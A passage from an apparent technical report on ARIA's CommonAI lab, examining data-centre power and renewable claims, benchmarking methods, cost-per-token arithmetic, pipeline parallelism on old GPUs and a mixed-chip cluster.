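| 5p, Kao Data's figure for the United States | £57,000 | £68,000 |

A PUE of 1.2 may not hold for a particular rack. If a chiller moves five units of heat for each unit of electricity, it uses 26 kilowatts to cool a 130-kilowatt rack, which brings the PUE to 1.2 before any other losses. In cold weather, outside air can provide much of the cooling instead. For KLON-03, Kao Data promised to write a PUE into its service agreements but did not publish the number.

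PUE can also mislead anyone comparing air with liquid cooling, because the fans inside a server count as computing equipment. If an air-cooled rack uses 100 kilowatts, including 10 for its fans, and the building's overhead adds 20, the PUE is 1.2. If cold plates cut the fan power to 2 kilowatts and the overhead to 19, the total falls from 120 kilowatts to 111, but the PUE rises to 1.21. Total electricity for the same work is a better measure for the lab, and it directly affects the cost per token.

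If CommonAI added a 130-kilowatt rack every six months for five years and ran every rack at full load until the end of that period, the electricity would cost about £7.7 million at Kao Data's price, or 11 per cent of the lab's £70 million budget. The real bill should be lower because experimental racks spend much of their time idle or disassembled.

### What "100 per cent renewable" covers

Kao Data says that all the power at its Harlow campus is renewable. The campus takes its electricity from the national grid, which mixes power from wind farms, gas plants and every other source, so the claim has to rest on contracts and certificates.

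In Britain, the energy regulator, Ofgem, issues a certificate for each megawatt-hour that a renewable generator produces. A supplier can sell a customer a renewable tariff if it holds enough certificates to match the customer's use over the year. The certificates show that that much renewable electricity was generated and that no other supplier has counted it, but not that it was available when the customer needed it. A solar farm's output on a July afternoon can cover a data centre's use on a January night, when gas plants may be supplying much of the grid. Suppliers can also buy certificates separately from the electricity, often from wind farms that would have run anyway, so these purchases may do little to get new wind farms built.

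Under a power purchase agreement, a customer promises to buy electricity from a particular generator for years at an agreed price, and a developer can use that promise to borrow money for construction. Most colocation companies that sign one buy from a generator connected to the grid, according to Electrical Review's *Downing to build 40MW private-wire solar farm for Kao Data in Harlow* (2025). Kao Data has instead chosen a private wire, a cable that runs directly from the solar farm to its campus. In November 2025, it announced the agreement with Downing Renewable Developments, which will build and operate the farm (Kao Data, 2025).

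A private wire delivers the electricity physically and can save money. BCLP's *The Energy Nexus* (2026), a law firm's guide to such projects, says that the customer avoids many of the charges for using and balancing the grid and can fix a price for 15 to 25 years. But 40 megawatts is the farm's maximum output. British solar farms average roughly a tenth of their maximum over a year, so this one would supply about 4 megawatts on average. Nebius's equipment alone, with a PUE of 1.2, would draw 26.4 megawatts at full load. The farm would cover about 15 per cent of that over a year and none of it at night.

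In an interview with the trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres, Kao Data presented the farm as an alternative to "relying solely on grid-supplied renewable energy certificates". Once the farm is running, certificates or similar contracts will still have to cover most of Harlow's consumption. The 100 per cent claim can be correct in the annual accounts even though the campus runs partly on gas-fired electricity for many hours of the year.

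Kao Data says its standby generators run entirely on hydrotreated vegetable oil, a substitute for diesel, but HDR's permit application allows for either fuel. The choice has little effect on the campus's yearly emissions, since HDR expects each generator to run for only 13.5 hours of tests a year unless the grid fails.

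## How a trial rack is compared with commercial systems

The lab ends a trial by comparing a complete experimental rack with a system customers can already buy. ARIA has published an outline of the stages but no test procedure, so it is not yet publicly known which models, response speeds or prices CommonAI will use.

### The stages of a structured pilot

CommonAI first chooses one unproven technology, such as a start-up's accelerator. The rest of the rack should be equipment that already works. If the accelerator and the network were both new and the rack ran slowly, engineers would struggle to tell which was at fault.

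The engineers then fit the new part into the rack. An accelerator has to work with the servers' processors, power supplies and cooling, and exchange data with the other accelerators. A bad connection can make a chip look slow, so a careful team tests every connection before running a model.

Getting the software working can easily take longer. The server needs a driver to control the chip, and a compiler has to turn the model into instructions for it. The rack also needs a serving engine, which accepts users' requests, groups them and passes them to the chips. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source engines. Engineers usually start with a small model and compare its answers with those it gives on a GPU, because a speed test may not reveal that a chip is getting some of the arithmetic wrong.

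Next, ARIA wants outside users ("actual end users") to run models on every rack. Their requests arrive in bursts and vary in length, which exposes problems that would not appear in a steady test, such as one very long document delaying the requests queued behind it.

Finally, CommonAI compares the whole rack with a commercial system. This shows whether the rack is competitive, but not how much of the difference comes from the unproven component. Engineers could measure that by running the same rack again with an ordinary component in its place. ARIA has not said whether they will.

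The plan for a new rack every six months was removed from the lab's page, but it probably still stands, since ARIA repeated it in its September article. The lab launched in late February, so at that pace the first rack was due by the end of August. ARIA wrote in the same article that the first cluster "is testing" its technology, so work had apparently begun, but it has not announced a finished trial. Four clusters in nine months would be well ahead of schedule if they were all working racks, but so far they are only announced projects.

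### Speed and energy

Throughput is the number of tokens a system produces each second for all its users together. Each user cares more about two delays. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the answer begin, including any time in a queue. Time per output token is the average gap between later tokens. Engineers often give the reciprocal of this gap, the number of tokens each user receives per second, which they call interactivity. Energy per token is the system's power divided by its throughput.

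The H100 from the earlier example shows the trade-off between these measures. It can serve one user with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, or twelve such users at once before its memory is full.

| Measure | One user | Twelve users at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 0.28 s | 0.28 to 3.4 s |
| Time per output token | 21 ms | 24 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 47 | 42 |
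| Throughput during decode | 47 tokens/s | 500 tokens/s |
| Energy per token during decode | Up to 15 J | Up to 1.4 J |

Because the twelve users share each reading of the weights, throughput rises more than tenfold while each user's answer slows only slightly. The wait for the first token is longer, reaching 3.4 seconds for the last user if all twelve prompts arrive together and the chip processes them one by one. The energy figures assume that the H100 draws its full 700 watts and exclude the rest of the server.

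### Cost per million tokens

Cost combines the speed of a rack with the price of owning and running it:

cost per million tokens = (capital + power + hosting cost per hour) ÷ millions of tokens per hour.

SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* gives the same calculation for a single GPU, with all the costs of ownership in one hourly figure.

A hypothetical rack costs £3 million, draws 130 kilowatts and produces 100,000 tokens a second. Its owner writes it off over four years, or 35,040 hours, and pays 20.5p per kilowatt-hour for electricity, which is Kao Data's figure.

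- Capital: £3,000,000 ÷ 35,040 = about £86 an hour
- Power: 130 × £0.205 = about £27 an hour
- Output: 100,000 × 3,600 = 360 million tokens an hour
- Cost: £112 ÷ 360 = about £0.31 per million tokens

This cost excludes hosting because the price CommonAI pays is not public. Cooling and other overheads at a PUE of 1.2 would raise it to £0.33.

The cost depends more on assumptions about use than on the price of electricity. If requests kept the rack only half busy, the cost would approach £0.62. If better hardware made the rack obsolete after two years, the cost would be £0.55 even at full load. Halving the rack's electricity use would save only 12 per cent. A start-up with a very energy-efficient chip therefore also needs a low purchase price or high throughput to reduce the total cost much.

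The cost per token for the same rack also depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose the 100,000 tokens a second included prompts, and every request had 2,000 prompt tokens and 500 answer tokens. The rack would then generate only 20,000 answer tokens a second, and a million of them would cost £1.56.

### Amdahl's law and the 1,000-fold target

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a system:

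overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s),

where p is the share of the time that the part takes and s is how many times faster it becomes. If a part takes 30 per cent of the time and a start-up doubles its speed, the whole system becomes 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15), or 1.18 times as fast. If the part took no time at all, the system would still be only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70 per cent would remain.

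Speeding up the same part helps more once the others are faster. If engineers first double the speed of everything else, the unchanged part takes 46 per cent of the new running time, and doubling its speed then makes the whole system 1.3 times as fast. A technology that does poorly in this year's rack might therefore deserve another trial in a later one.

ARIA's Scaling Compute programme aims to cut costs more than 1,000-fold. This target applies to the whole programme, so no single rack has to meet it. The cost being targeted has also changed: *Moving Targets in AI* (Bramhavar, 2025) described it as the cost of training large models, while ARIA's September 2026 article refers to the cost of running large-scale AI. Bramhavar had asked the programme's 12 teams whether to replace the cost target with a hardware measure, such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred cost, provided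 that it included everything, because hardware specifications leave out too much.

The same arithmetic applies to cost as to time. For a 1,000-fold reduction, anything that makes up more than 0.1 per cent of today's cost must shrink. The invented rack would have to produce a million tokens for about 0.03p. Free hardware would cut its costs only about fourfold, because the electricity bill would remain. Energy per token would still have to fall about 240-fold to meet the target.

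A structured pilot changes one technology at a time, which makes the result easier to interpret but limits the gain from each rack. If every rack halved the cost and the savings multiplied, the lab could reach its target with ten racks, built over five years. With a 1.18-fold improvement per rack, it would need 43 racks and more than 20 years. The target is realistic only if some technologies change how the whole system works, or if gains in models and software count towards it.

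Nvidia's 2025 GB300 delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar of purchase price as the company's 2016 P100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Software has added to that gain, but changes in chip prices and speeds alone fell far short of a 1,000-fold improvement over those roughly nine years.

### The public benchmarks

CommonAI can compare its racks with published results from two main sources. MLCommons, a non-profit whose members include the large chipmakers, runs the MLPerf Inference benchmark. Companies run specified models on their own systems and submit the results for review, traditionally twice a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, which continuously tests more than 1,000 chips and publishes the software settings with the results.

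A record 24 organisations took part in the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, according to *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026). Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the company reached 2.5 million tokens a second with 288 GPUs, or about 8,700 per GPU. But this was an offline test, in which all the requests are available at the start and no user is waiting. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that chipmakers also chose different models, scenarios and system sizes, so their results were only partly comparable.

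In March MLCommons (2026) introduced a second benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, which suits the lab better. The test program needs only a network address to send requests to, so it should work with a rack that uses any kind of chip. Companies can submit results at any time. They test a system with different numbers of simultaneous requests, and MLCommons shows only the measured points, without a smooth line between them that might suggest performance no one has achieved.

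A July result from the cloud company CoreWeave shows why the extra detail is useful. Its system produced 441,740 tokens a second from 68 GPUs while handling 16,384 requests at once. Each request received about 27 tokens a second, and one in twenty waited more than 5.77 seconds for its first token. Such a system would work well for summarising documents overnight, but someone holding a conversation would find it frustrating.

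### What can make a comparison unfair

Identical machines can have very different throughput depending on the number of simultaneous requests, or batch size. An H100 serving twelve users has more than ten times the throughput of one serving a single user. A start-up that tested its chip with one request and a GPU with twelve would make the chip look much worse than it is, while the reverse would give it a false advantage.

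Giving both systems the same limit on response time solves most of this problem. InferenceX repeats each test with more and more users and compares systems at the same interactivity, measured in tokens per second per user. It uses a speed that 90 per cent of measurements meet, because an average could obscure a slow minority. Which system performs better can depend on the speed required. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack with smaller servers that hold eight B200 GPUs of the same generation. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as each GPU in the smaller servers. At 130, the advantage had nearly disappeared and the rack cost more per token.

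SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* includes an even more demanding case from August, in which each user of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro receives 200 tokens a second. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a million tokens cost $1.41 on servers with Nvidia's B300, $2.10 on a GB300 NVL72 rack and $5.92 on a GB200 NVL72. AMD's MI355X could not reach that speed. In long sessions with AI agents, none of the systems SemiAnalysis had data for could reach it either.

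Agents, which are programs that use a model repeatedly to complete a task, produce very different traffic from a chatbot. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes a test based on 393 recorded coding sessions, in which the median request had 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output. Most of the input repeats what the model has already read, so a system with room for a large KV cache can avoid processing it again. A chip that excels at prefill would therefore have much less of an advantage on this test than on one with fresh prompts. CommonAI could reasonably choose either kind of test, but it would have to choose before seeing the scores.

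Numerical precision affects speed and quality. A chip that stores each weight in four bits instead of eight reads half as much data per token, so decode can be up to twice as fast. Patel and colleagues found that a GB300 NVL72 produced up to 65 times as many tokens per GPU as an H100 when both used eight bits, and up to 100 times as many when the GB300 used four bits and the H100 used eight. But rounding the weights can make a model's answers worse, so MLPerf sets quality targets and SemiAnalysis checks accuracy for every result.

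Immature software may be the biggest problem for the lab's partners. When AMD's engineers first ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the MI355X, each GPU produced 20 tokens a second. After 26 days and 31 sets of software improvements, the same chip produced 2,256, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*. A start-up has far fewer programmers than AMD, so a trial that ended in the first week could make a promising design look a hundred times worse than it is.

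The choice of software can also change the result for a finished product. On another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, Nvidia's systems were up to five times cheaper per token than AMD's at 150 tokens a second per user when both used the open-source engine SGLang. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, also tested AMD's own engine, which let AMD beat Nvidia's GB300 rack over part of the range. Artificial Analysis, which runs a rival benchmark, warns that systems may have more room for improvement when its own staff, rather than the manufacturer, configure them.

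Uneven tuning could bias CommonAI's comparisons in either direction. The start-up's engineers will tune the experimental rack, while the commercial one may get only standard settings. Alternatively, the commercial rack may benefit from years of work by thousands of programmers, while the new one has had only a few months. Publishing an early score and a later one for the new rack would at least show how quickly it was improving.

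Prices are hard to compare because a prototype has no market price. CommonAI could count what the rack cost to build, but hand-made parts are expensive, so the result would be unfair to the start-up. It could use the start-up's forecast for mass production, but start-ups tend to be optimistic. Nvidia's selling price includes a high profit margin, so a rival's manufacturing cost will look low beside it even if the two chips cost the same to make. Nvidia could also cut its price in response. Instead of using list prices, SemiAnalysis estimates what each system costs its operator to own. In July, its estimate for the GB200 NVL72 was $1.84 an hour per GPU.

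A low chip price may not be enough to make a competitor cheaper than Nvidia. For GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens a second per user, Quilici and colleagues concluded that Nvidia would be cheaper per token even if a competitor gave its chips away. The competitor's customers would still pay for hosting, power and other running costs, and would get far fewer tokens for the money.

SemiAnalysis recommends that users of its benchmark compare systems using the same model, precision, memory limits and test procedure, and that they include configurations that failed or were unstable. Including those configurations would be especially useful for the lab, because an experimental rack that runs fast for an hour and then crashes is still far from being a product.

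### The falling cost of commercial systems

The commercial system also improves while CommonAI builds its rack. Nvidia says software alone increased the throughput of its GB300 NVL72 by up to 2.7 times between two rounds of MLPerf Inference. Suppose a start-up's rack costs half as much per token as Nvidia's when the project begins. If the throughput of Nvidia's rack then increases 2.7-fold at the same hourly cost, the start-up's rack will cost 35 per cent more per token by the time it is ready, unless its own software has also improved.

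An old baseline can therefore make new hardware look much better than it is. In July 2026 CoreWeave published early tests comparing Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with a GB200 NVL72 running 2025 software. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimated that, at 200 tokens a second per user, the new rack cost about a fifth as much per token as the GB200 with 2025 software, and about a third as much as the GB200 with July 2026 software.

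The July tests used an older model, DeepSeek-R1, and relatively short prompts. On that workload, Rubin produced about four times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack at 200 tokens a second per user. A month later, Nvidia tested Rubin on long agent sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro and measured up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at 160 tokens a second per user. New hardware can therefore raise the baseline much more on some workloads than on others. A start-up that planned around the GB300 may have to compete with Rubin instead.

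Costs can change during a trial. In November, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* showed that the cost of serving GLM models at 100 tokens a second per user had fallen by 53 per cent on B200 servers since 2 October. The cost on AMD's MI355X had risen by 7 per cent since 6 October. CommonAI would get the most reliable comparison by running both systems in the same week, with the best software available for each, and repeating the commercial test when it publishes.

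In February 2025, ARIA's Bramhavar announced that a team would measure the costs and bottlenecks of the latest commercial hardware, building on MLPerf, and publish a report every quarter. The work was to run from May 2025 until autumn 2027. These reports could give the lab an up-to-date baseline, but ARIA's recent descriptions of the lab include no figures from them. ARIA also has not named a replacement for Sequrity.AI, its original partner for these comparisons.

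By late November 2026, ARIA's pages about the lab reported no performance or cost results from any of the four clusters.

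## The first cluster: splitting a model across cheaper and older GPUs

The lab's first cluster tests whether pipeline parallelism can get useful performance from cheap or old GPUs. This technique splits a model that is too big for one card across several, in a way that lets the cards send each other little data. If the cluster works, a company could serve large models on gaming cards or on GPUs that cloud operators are retiring. The cards are ordinary products, so the unproven part is the software that divides the work among them.

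ARIA names Quettaflop AI as the technology partner without describing the company, which appears to have published nothing about the project. Testing had apparently begun by September, but neither ARIA nor CommonAI has said which GPUs the cluster uses, how many it has or which models it runs.

Sequrity.AI, which was to optimise the first clusters and help with the benchmarking, seems to have closed. A copy of its home page, saved on an unrelated website on 21 June 2026, has a notice at the top that the company "is winding down". Its product protected AI agents from prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads. The founders, including Aaron Zhao, also knew about hardware. Zhao leads a laboratory at Imperial College London that works on efficient AI and accelerator design, and did a doctorate under Robert Mullins, one of CommonAI's founders.

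Quettaflop AI may have taken over the optimisation, since dividing a model among GPUs is largely software work. It would be a poor choice to do the benchmarking, because it would be judging its own cluster.

### Splitting by layer or within each layer

A language model is a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples has 80 layers. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, twice as much as at the 8 bits assumed earlier. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, has 24 gigabytes of memory. Eight of these cards could hold the model, with ten layers, or 17.5 gigabytes of weights, on each.

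In pipeline parallelism, each card is a stage. The software divides the incoming work into small batches, and the first card runs the first batch through layers 1 to 10. It passes the results to the second card, which runs them through layers 11 to 20 while the first card starts on the second batch. By the eighth step, the first batch has reached the last card and all eight cards are busy.

For each token, a card passes on 8,192 numbers, a count known as the model's hidden size. At two bytes each, they take up about 16 kilobytes, which an ordinary 1-gigabit office network can carry in 0.13 milliseconds.

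Tensor parallelism instead splits every layer across the cards, as in the earlier example of eight H100s. All eight cards work on the same tokens at once, and none can continue until they have combined their partial results, which happens 160 times per token. Kentino's *Inference Clusters*, a hardware vendor's guide, gives the size of each exchange as about 512 kilobytes when 32 users are waiting for a token, so generating one token for each user requires about 80 megabytes. An eight-stage pipeline would pass less than 4 megabytes between stages for the same users.

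This is why tensor parallelism needs fast links. Nvidia's NVLink, which connects its data-centre GPUs, carries 900 gigabytes a second. A current PCIe slot, the standard socket for a graphics card, carries 64 in each direction, and the 3090 uses an older version that is half as fast. On models of about this size, Kentino estimates that each card contributes about 92 per cent of its full speed over NVLink and 70 to 78 per cent over PCIe. Kentino recommends switching to pipeline parallelism beyond four PCIe cards. *SiPipe* (2025), a research paper on pipelined inference, puts the limit for tensor parallelism at four to eight GPUs.

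Engineers can also combine the two, with tensor parallelism inside each server and a pipeline between servers. The network between servers is much slower than the links inside one, so *Deployment and Inference*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, advises researchers to run a job on as few servers as possible.

### How long the stages stand idle

A pipeline wastes time while it fills and empties. Suppose there are p stages and m small batches, and every stage takes one step per batch. The first batch comes out after p steps and each later one follows a step behind, so the whole job takes m + p − 1 steps. Each stage works for m of them and waits for the other p − 1:

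idle fraction = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1).

| Small batches through eight stages | Steps in total | Share of time each card is idle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 88% |
| 8 | 15 | 47% |
| 24 | 31 | 23% |
| 56 | 63 | 11% |

Prefill, in which the model reads the prompt, suits a pipeline because the software can cut the prompt into pieces and send them through one after another. A 3090 can do roughly 70 trillion operations a second. If a 2,000-token prompt went through as a single batch, each card would need half a second and the user would wait four seconds. Eight pieces of 250 tokens would take 15 shorter steps, or 0.94 seconds in total.

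Cutting the prompt into more pieces would reduce the idle time given by the formula, but the prompt would take longer to process. With 56 pieces, each would have only about 36 tokens, and a card would spend 19 milliseconds per piece reading its weights from memory and only 9 on the arithmetic. The prompt would take about 1.2 seconds, even though the cards would be idle for just 11 per cent of the time.

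LMSYS's *Pipeline Parallelism in SGLang* (2026) tested this method with DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. It compared one group of eight GPUs using tensor parallelism with four such groups connected as a four-stage pipeline, which took in prompts in pieces of about 12,000 tokens. The pipeline processed prompts 3.31 times as fast, or 83 per cent of the ideal fourfold gain. But LMSYS used the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia designed to meet American export rules. Although the H20 is weak at arithmetic, it has fast memory and NVLink, so the result is better evidence for pipelines than for cheap cards.

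### Writing the answer

Decode, in which the model writes its answer, is harder to pipeline. The first stage can't start on a user's second token until the last stage has finished the first token. SemiAnalysis' *Pipeline parallelism* explains that with one request running, only one stage works at a time. If a model's 140 gigabytes of weights are split across eight 3090s, each card holds 17.5 gigabytes. A 3090 reads its memory at 936 gigabytes a second, so it takes 18.7 milliseconds to read its share. Eight cards in turn take 150 milliseconds, so the user gets fewer than seven tokens a second. Dividing the model among 16 cards wouldn't help, because they would still read the same 140 gigabytes in turn for each token.

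Serving many users solves part of the problem. The operator can divide them into eight small batches. By the time the eighth batch has passed through the first card, the first batch has passed through the last card, and its next tokens can enter the pipeline. The pipeline then stays full until the users' answers end, so the formula's 47 per cent applies only to a single round. With four batches, half the cards would be idle at any moment.

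But using eight small batches to keep the cards busy makes each card read its weights eight times per round instead of once. Prime Intellect, a company that trains and runs models on scattered computers, notes that small batches work well in training but not in inference, where memory speed limits performance.

After the weights and some working space, the eight 3090s have about 40 gigabytes left for the KV cache, which stores results so the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. That is enough for 48 requests of 2,500 tokens. Running all 48 as one batch would use only one card at a time and produce about 250 tokens a second. Splitting them into eight batches of six would keep all eight cards busy but raise output by only about a quarter, to about 310 tokens a second.

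With tensor parallelism, all eight cards read their share of the weights at the same time. Reading the weights and the KV cache for all 48 users takes 24 milliseconds, and the 160 exchanges between cards add to that. A pipeline would be faster only if each exchange took more than about 0.8 milliseconds, as it would between separate machines on a 10-gigabit network. If the cards share a server and can each send 8 gigabytes a second, an exchange takes about 0.17 milliseconds, and tensor parallelism produces three times as many tokens as the pipeline.

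A pipeline is faster for processing prompts. With the other method, each exchange covers 2,000 tokens instead of 48, so the 160 exchanges take about 1.1 seconds at 8 gigabytes a second, on top of half a second of arithmetic. A full pipeline finishes a prompt every half-second. For a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the two methods are almost equally fast on these cards. A pipeline is therefore most promising for work with long prompts and short answers, such as classifying long documents, or for cards spread over several machines.

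### Tests on real hardware

Most published evidence covers only part of the question behind the cluster. In *LLM Inference Across NVLink and InfiniBand*, Zhang ran the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 at 16 bits, using tensor parallelism over NVLink. Four GPUs produced 60.8 tokens a second and eight produced 99.5, enough to write a 512-token answer in just over five seconds. The eight-GPU speed is about 15 times what one user would get from the pipeline of 3090s. Doubling the GPUs in a pipeline would not have produced a similar gain for a single answer.

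Results from small desktop machines are discouraging. StorageReview tested clusters of Nvidia's DGX Spark, a compact computer for AI developers, and described experiments in which the network between the machines became the largest source of delay. With models large enough to justify a cluster, speed could fall below ten tokens a second per user. The reviewers thought such a set-up was good for learning but not for serving customers. The network may not be the only cause, though, since the Spark reads its memory at less than a third of the 3090's speed.

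The most optimistic estimate comes from Doubleword's *Chasing Cheap Tokens*, which concludes that a service built on cheaper GPUs could sell tokens for 40 to 65 per cent less if customers accepted slower responses. For models that do not fit on one card, the company proposes a pipeline of RTX 5090s, Nvidia's 2025 gaming cards. The saving depends on someone building the service, and Doubleword has a commercial interest in inference. Still, its choice of customer makes sense, because people who run jobs overnight do not care how fast each answer appears.

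CommonAI will probably have to measure the old cards itself. The second version of InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark, covers Nvidia GPUs from the past four years, so it can provide scores for the commercial system but not for a card as old as the 3090.

### Cheap cards and expensive electricity

Two H100s can also hold the 140-gigabyte model, with room for about 20 requests. The table compares them with the eight 3090s, assuming every card draws its full rated power, electricity costs 20.5p per kilowatt-hour and the data centre has a PUE of 1.2. Machine time is each request's share of the system's time, where a request has a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer.

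| Measure | Eight 3090s, pipeline | Eight 3090s, tensor | Two H100s, tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests at once | 48 | 48 | 20 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 6.5 | 19 | 38 |
| Throughput during decode | 310 tokens/s | 930 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s |
| Machine time per request | 2.1 s | 2.2 s | 0.8 s |
| Power of the GPUs | 2.8 kW | 2.8 kW | 1.4 kW |
| Electricity per 1,000 requests | 40p | 42p | 8p |

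An operator would need about 21 of the old cards in a pipeline to do the work of two H100s. If a used 3090 costs £700 and an H100 £20,000, the old cards save about £25,000 at the start. Running day and night, they also use about £12,500 more electricity a year, which would cancel the saving in two years. At the American electricity price of 5p, that would take about eight years. Old GPUs are therefore hard to run economically in Britain unless they are switched off much of the time.

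These prices are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out servers and hosting, which would cost more for 21 cards than for two. An operator could recover some of the difference by capping the cards' power, which slows them little when memory speed is the bottleneck. The cluster would be easy to house. A standard rack at Harlow provides 5 kilowatts, enough for eight 3090s, which draw 2.8 kilowatts, and a server or two. The cards need no liquid cooling.

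The H100 is itself old by now. In the SemiAnalysis test at eight bits, a GB300 produced 65 times as many tokens as an H100, and it draws perhaps three times the power. On a workload like that, even a free H100 would cost more in electricity than a GB300 would cost to buy and run for the same output. Older GPUs are more likely to be worth using where an operator already owns them or has too few users to fill a new rack.

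Storing the weights in fewer bits could help more than any way of splitting them. At four bits, the model shrinks to 35 gigabytes and fits on two 3090s, and a single user's speed rises from under 7 tokens a second to about 27. The answers may get slightly worse. The same change would also let the model run on one H100, so it makes old cards more usable but not necessarily more competitive.

A long chain of old cards is also less reliable. If each card has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, a set of eight has a 34 per cent chance of losing at least one. When any card fails, the pipeline stops and the part of the KV cache on that card is lost, so the software has to process the users' prompts again. Spare cards are cheap, but someone has to notice the fault and replace the card.

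Both kinds of old GPU can be difficult to use in a commercial data centre. Nvidia's driver licence for its GeForce gaming cards has barred most data-centre use since late 2017, so CommonAI might need Nvidia's permission to run 3090s at Kao Data. Retired data-centre cards avoid that restriction, but some are losing software support. CUDA 13, the 2025 version of Nvidia's programming tools, dropped support for the V100, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU in 2017.

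## The second cluster: dividing work among different kinds of chip

The lab's second cluster is for testing whether one system can combine different kinds of accelerator and give each the work it does best. Most AI data centres use a single type of GPU for everything, although reading a prompt and writing an answer place very different demands on a chip. A mixed system could be cheaper to run if its software sends each piece of work to the right chip and the data arrives quickly enough.

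### Callosum and its scaling law

The technology partner is Callosum, a London start-up that writes such software and makes no chips. Its founders, Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg, met as doctoral students at Cambridge and think computers should combine specialised parts as the brain does. Kahn (2026) reported in *Startup aiming to break Nvidia’s strangehold on AI data center workloads* that the software can distribute work among Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and accelerators from the start-ups Cerebras and SambaNova.

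Neither ARIA nor Callosum has said which of these chips the cluster will use. In a conference talk, *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence*, Callosum engineer Bertagnoli (2026) put ARIA's grant for operating Britain's first co-located cluster of mixed chips at "3 million", without naming a currency. But Callosum's announcement described research and development with CommonAI, not a finished cluster, according to AI Engineer's annotated version of the talk, *Scaling Intelligence Across Models, Workflows, and Chips* (2026). ARIA has not published a start date.

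The British state also owns part of Callosum. Its Sovereign AI fund first invested in April, according to the fund's *Our first investment* (2026), and invested again in August, when Callosum raised $100 million. *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* (2026) notes that nobody has disclosed how much of that came from the state. A good result from the lab could raise the value of the state's stake, which is one more reason for CommonAI to publish its test procedure.

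ARIA wrote on an earlier version of its page about the lab that Callosum would "establish a new inference scaling law". A scaling law is a formula that predicts how performance improves as resources grow. The best-known ones relate a language model's error to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. A law for inference might predict how many tasks a system completes per pound as its owner adds more chips, or more kinds of chip. Callosum would have to measure systems of many sizes to find one, and a single experimental cluster can cover only a small part of that range.

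ARIA also described the result before the test, saying that the law would demonstrate "dramatically better" gains than "single-model approaches". Callosum could meet that description by using several models on identical GPUs, which would not test mixed hardware. ARIA has since removed the sentence from its page.

The theory behind the claim comes from Artis, Akarca and Achterberg's *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026). They simulate a group of agents, each with skills clustered around a speciality, and score how well the group covers a workload. With six agents, identical hardware scored 0.69 and hardware that matched the workload scored 0.94. A slight mismatch reduced the 0.94 to 0.81. In another simulation, mixed hardware came close to its best score with four agents, while identical hardware needed about 11.

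Artis and colleagues acknowledge that these sizes are in arbitrary units and that the two kinds of system would do equally well with unlimited resources. The second simulation also favours mixed hardware, because its workload has two peaks and the identical chips sit exactly halfway between them, where they suit neither. More seriously, the model does not cover agents with very different levels of overall skill, and in practice one company's chip may be faster than another's at everything.

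### Why the best chip depends on the task

The roofline model gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a particular task:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read its memory, and operations per byte is how much arithmetic it does on each byte it reads. On a graph of speed against operations per byte, the line slopes upwards and then goes flat, like a roof.

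The H100 from the earlier examples can do 1,000 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Its line goes flat at 1,000 ÷ 3.35, or about 300 operations per byte. During decode for one user, the chip uses each one-byte weight for two operations, so it can do at most 6.7 trillion operations a second, less than 1 per cent of its peak. During prefill of a 2,000-token prompt, it does 4,000 operations per byte, so it can run at full speed.

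Chip designers can put silicon and money into arithmetic or memory. A hypothetical prefill chip might do 2,000 trillion operations a second but read only 2 terabytes a second from memory, while a decode chip might do 250 trillion operations and read 10 terabytes. The table shows how long each would take to run the 70-gigabyte model for one user with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. It leaves out the smaller amount of time spent reading and processing the KV cache.

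| Hardware | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 s | 10.4 s | 11.8 s |
| Prefill chip alone | 0.7 s | 17.5 s | 18.2 s |
| Decode chip alone | 5.6 s | 3.5 s | 9.1 s |
| One of each | 0.7 s | 3.5 s | 4.2 s, plus moving the KV cache |

The pair uses two chips, so its speed alone doesn't show that it is better value. But one prefill chip could supply five decode chips, because it spends a fifth as long on each request as a decode chip does. Those six chips would complete about 1.4 requests a second, compared with 0.66 for six decode chips working separately and 0.51 for six H100s.

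Some real chips are just as specialised. Groq and Cerebras chips keep a model's weights in on-chip memory, which is very fast but takes up expensive silicon. Groq's first chip holds only 230 megabytes, so the 70-gigabyte model would need more than 300 of them. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. It says its newest rack, the CS-4, is particularly good at decode and can work with AMD or Amazon chips that handle prefill (SiliconANGLE, *AI workload optimization startup Callosum raises $100M*, 2026).

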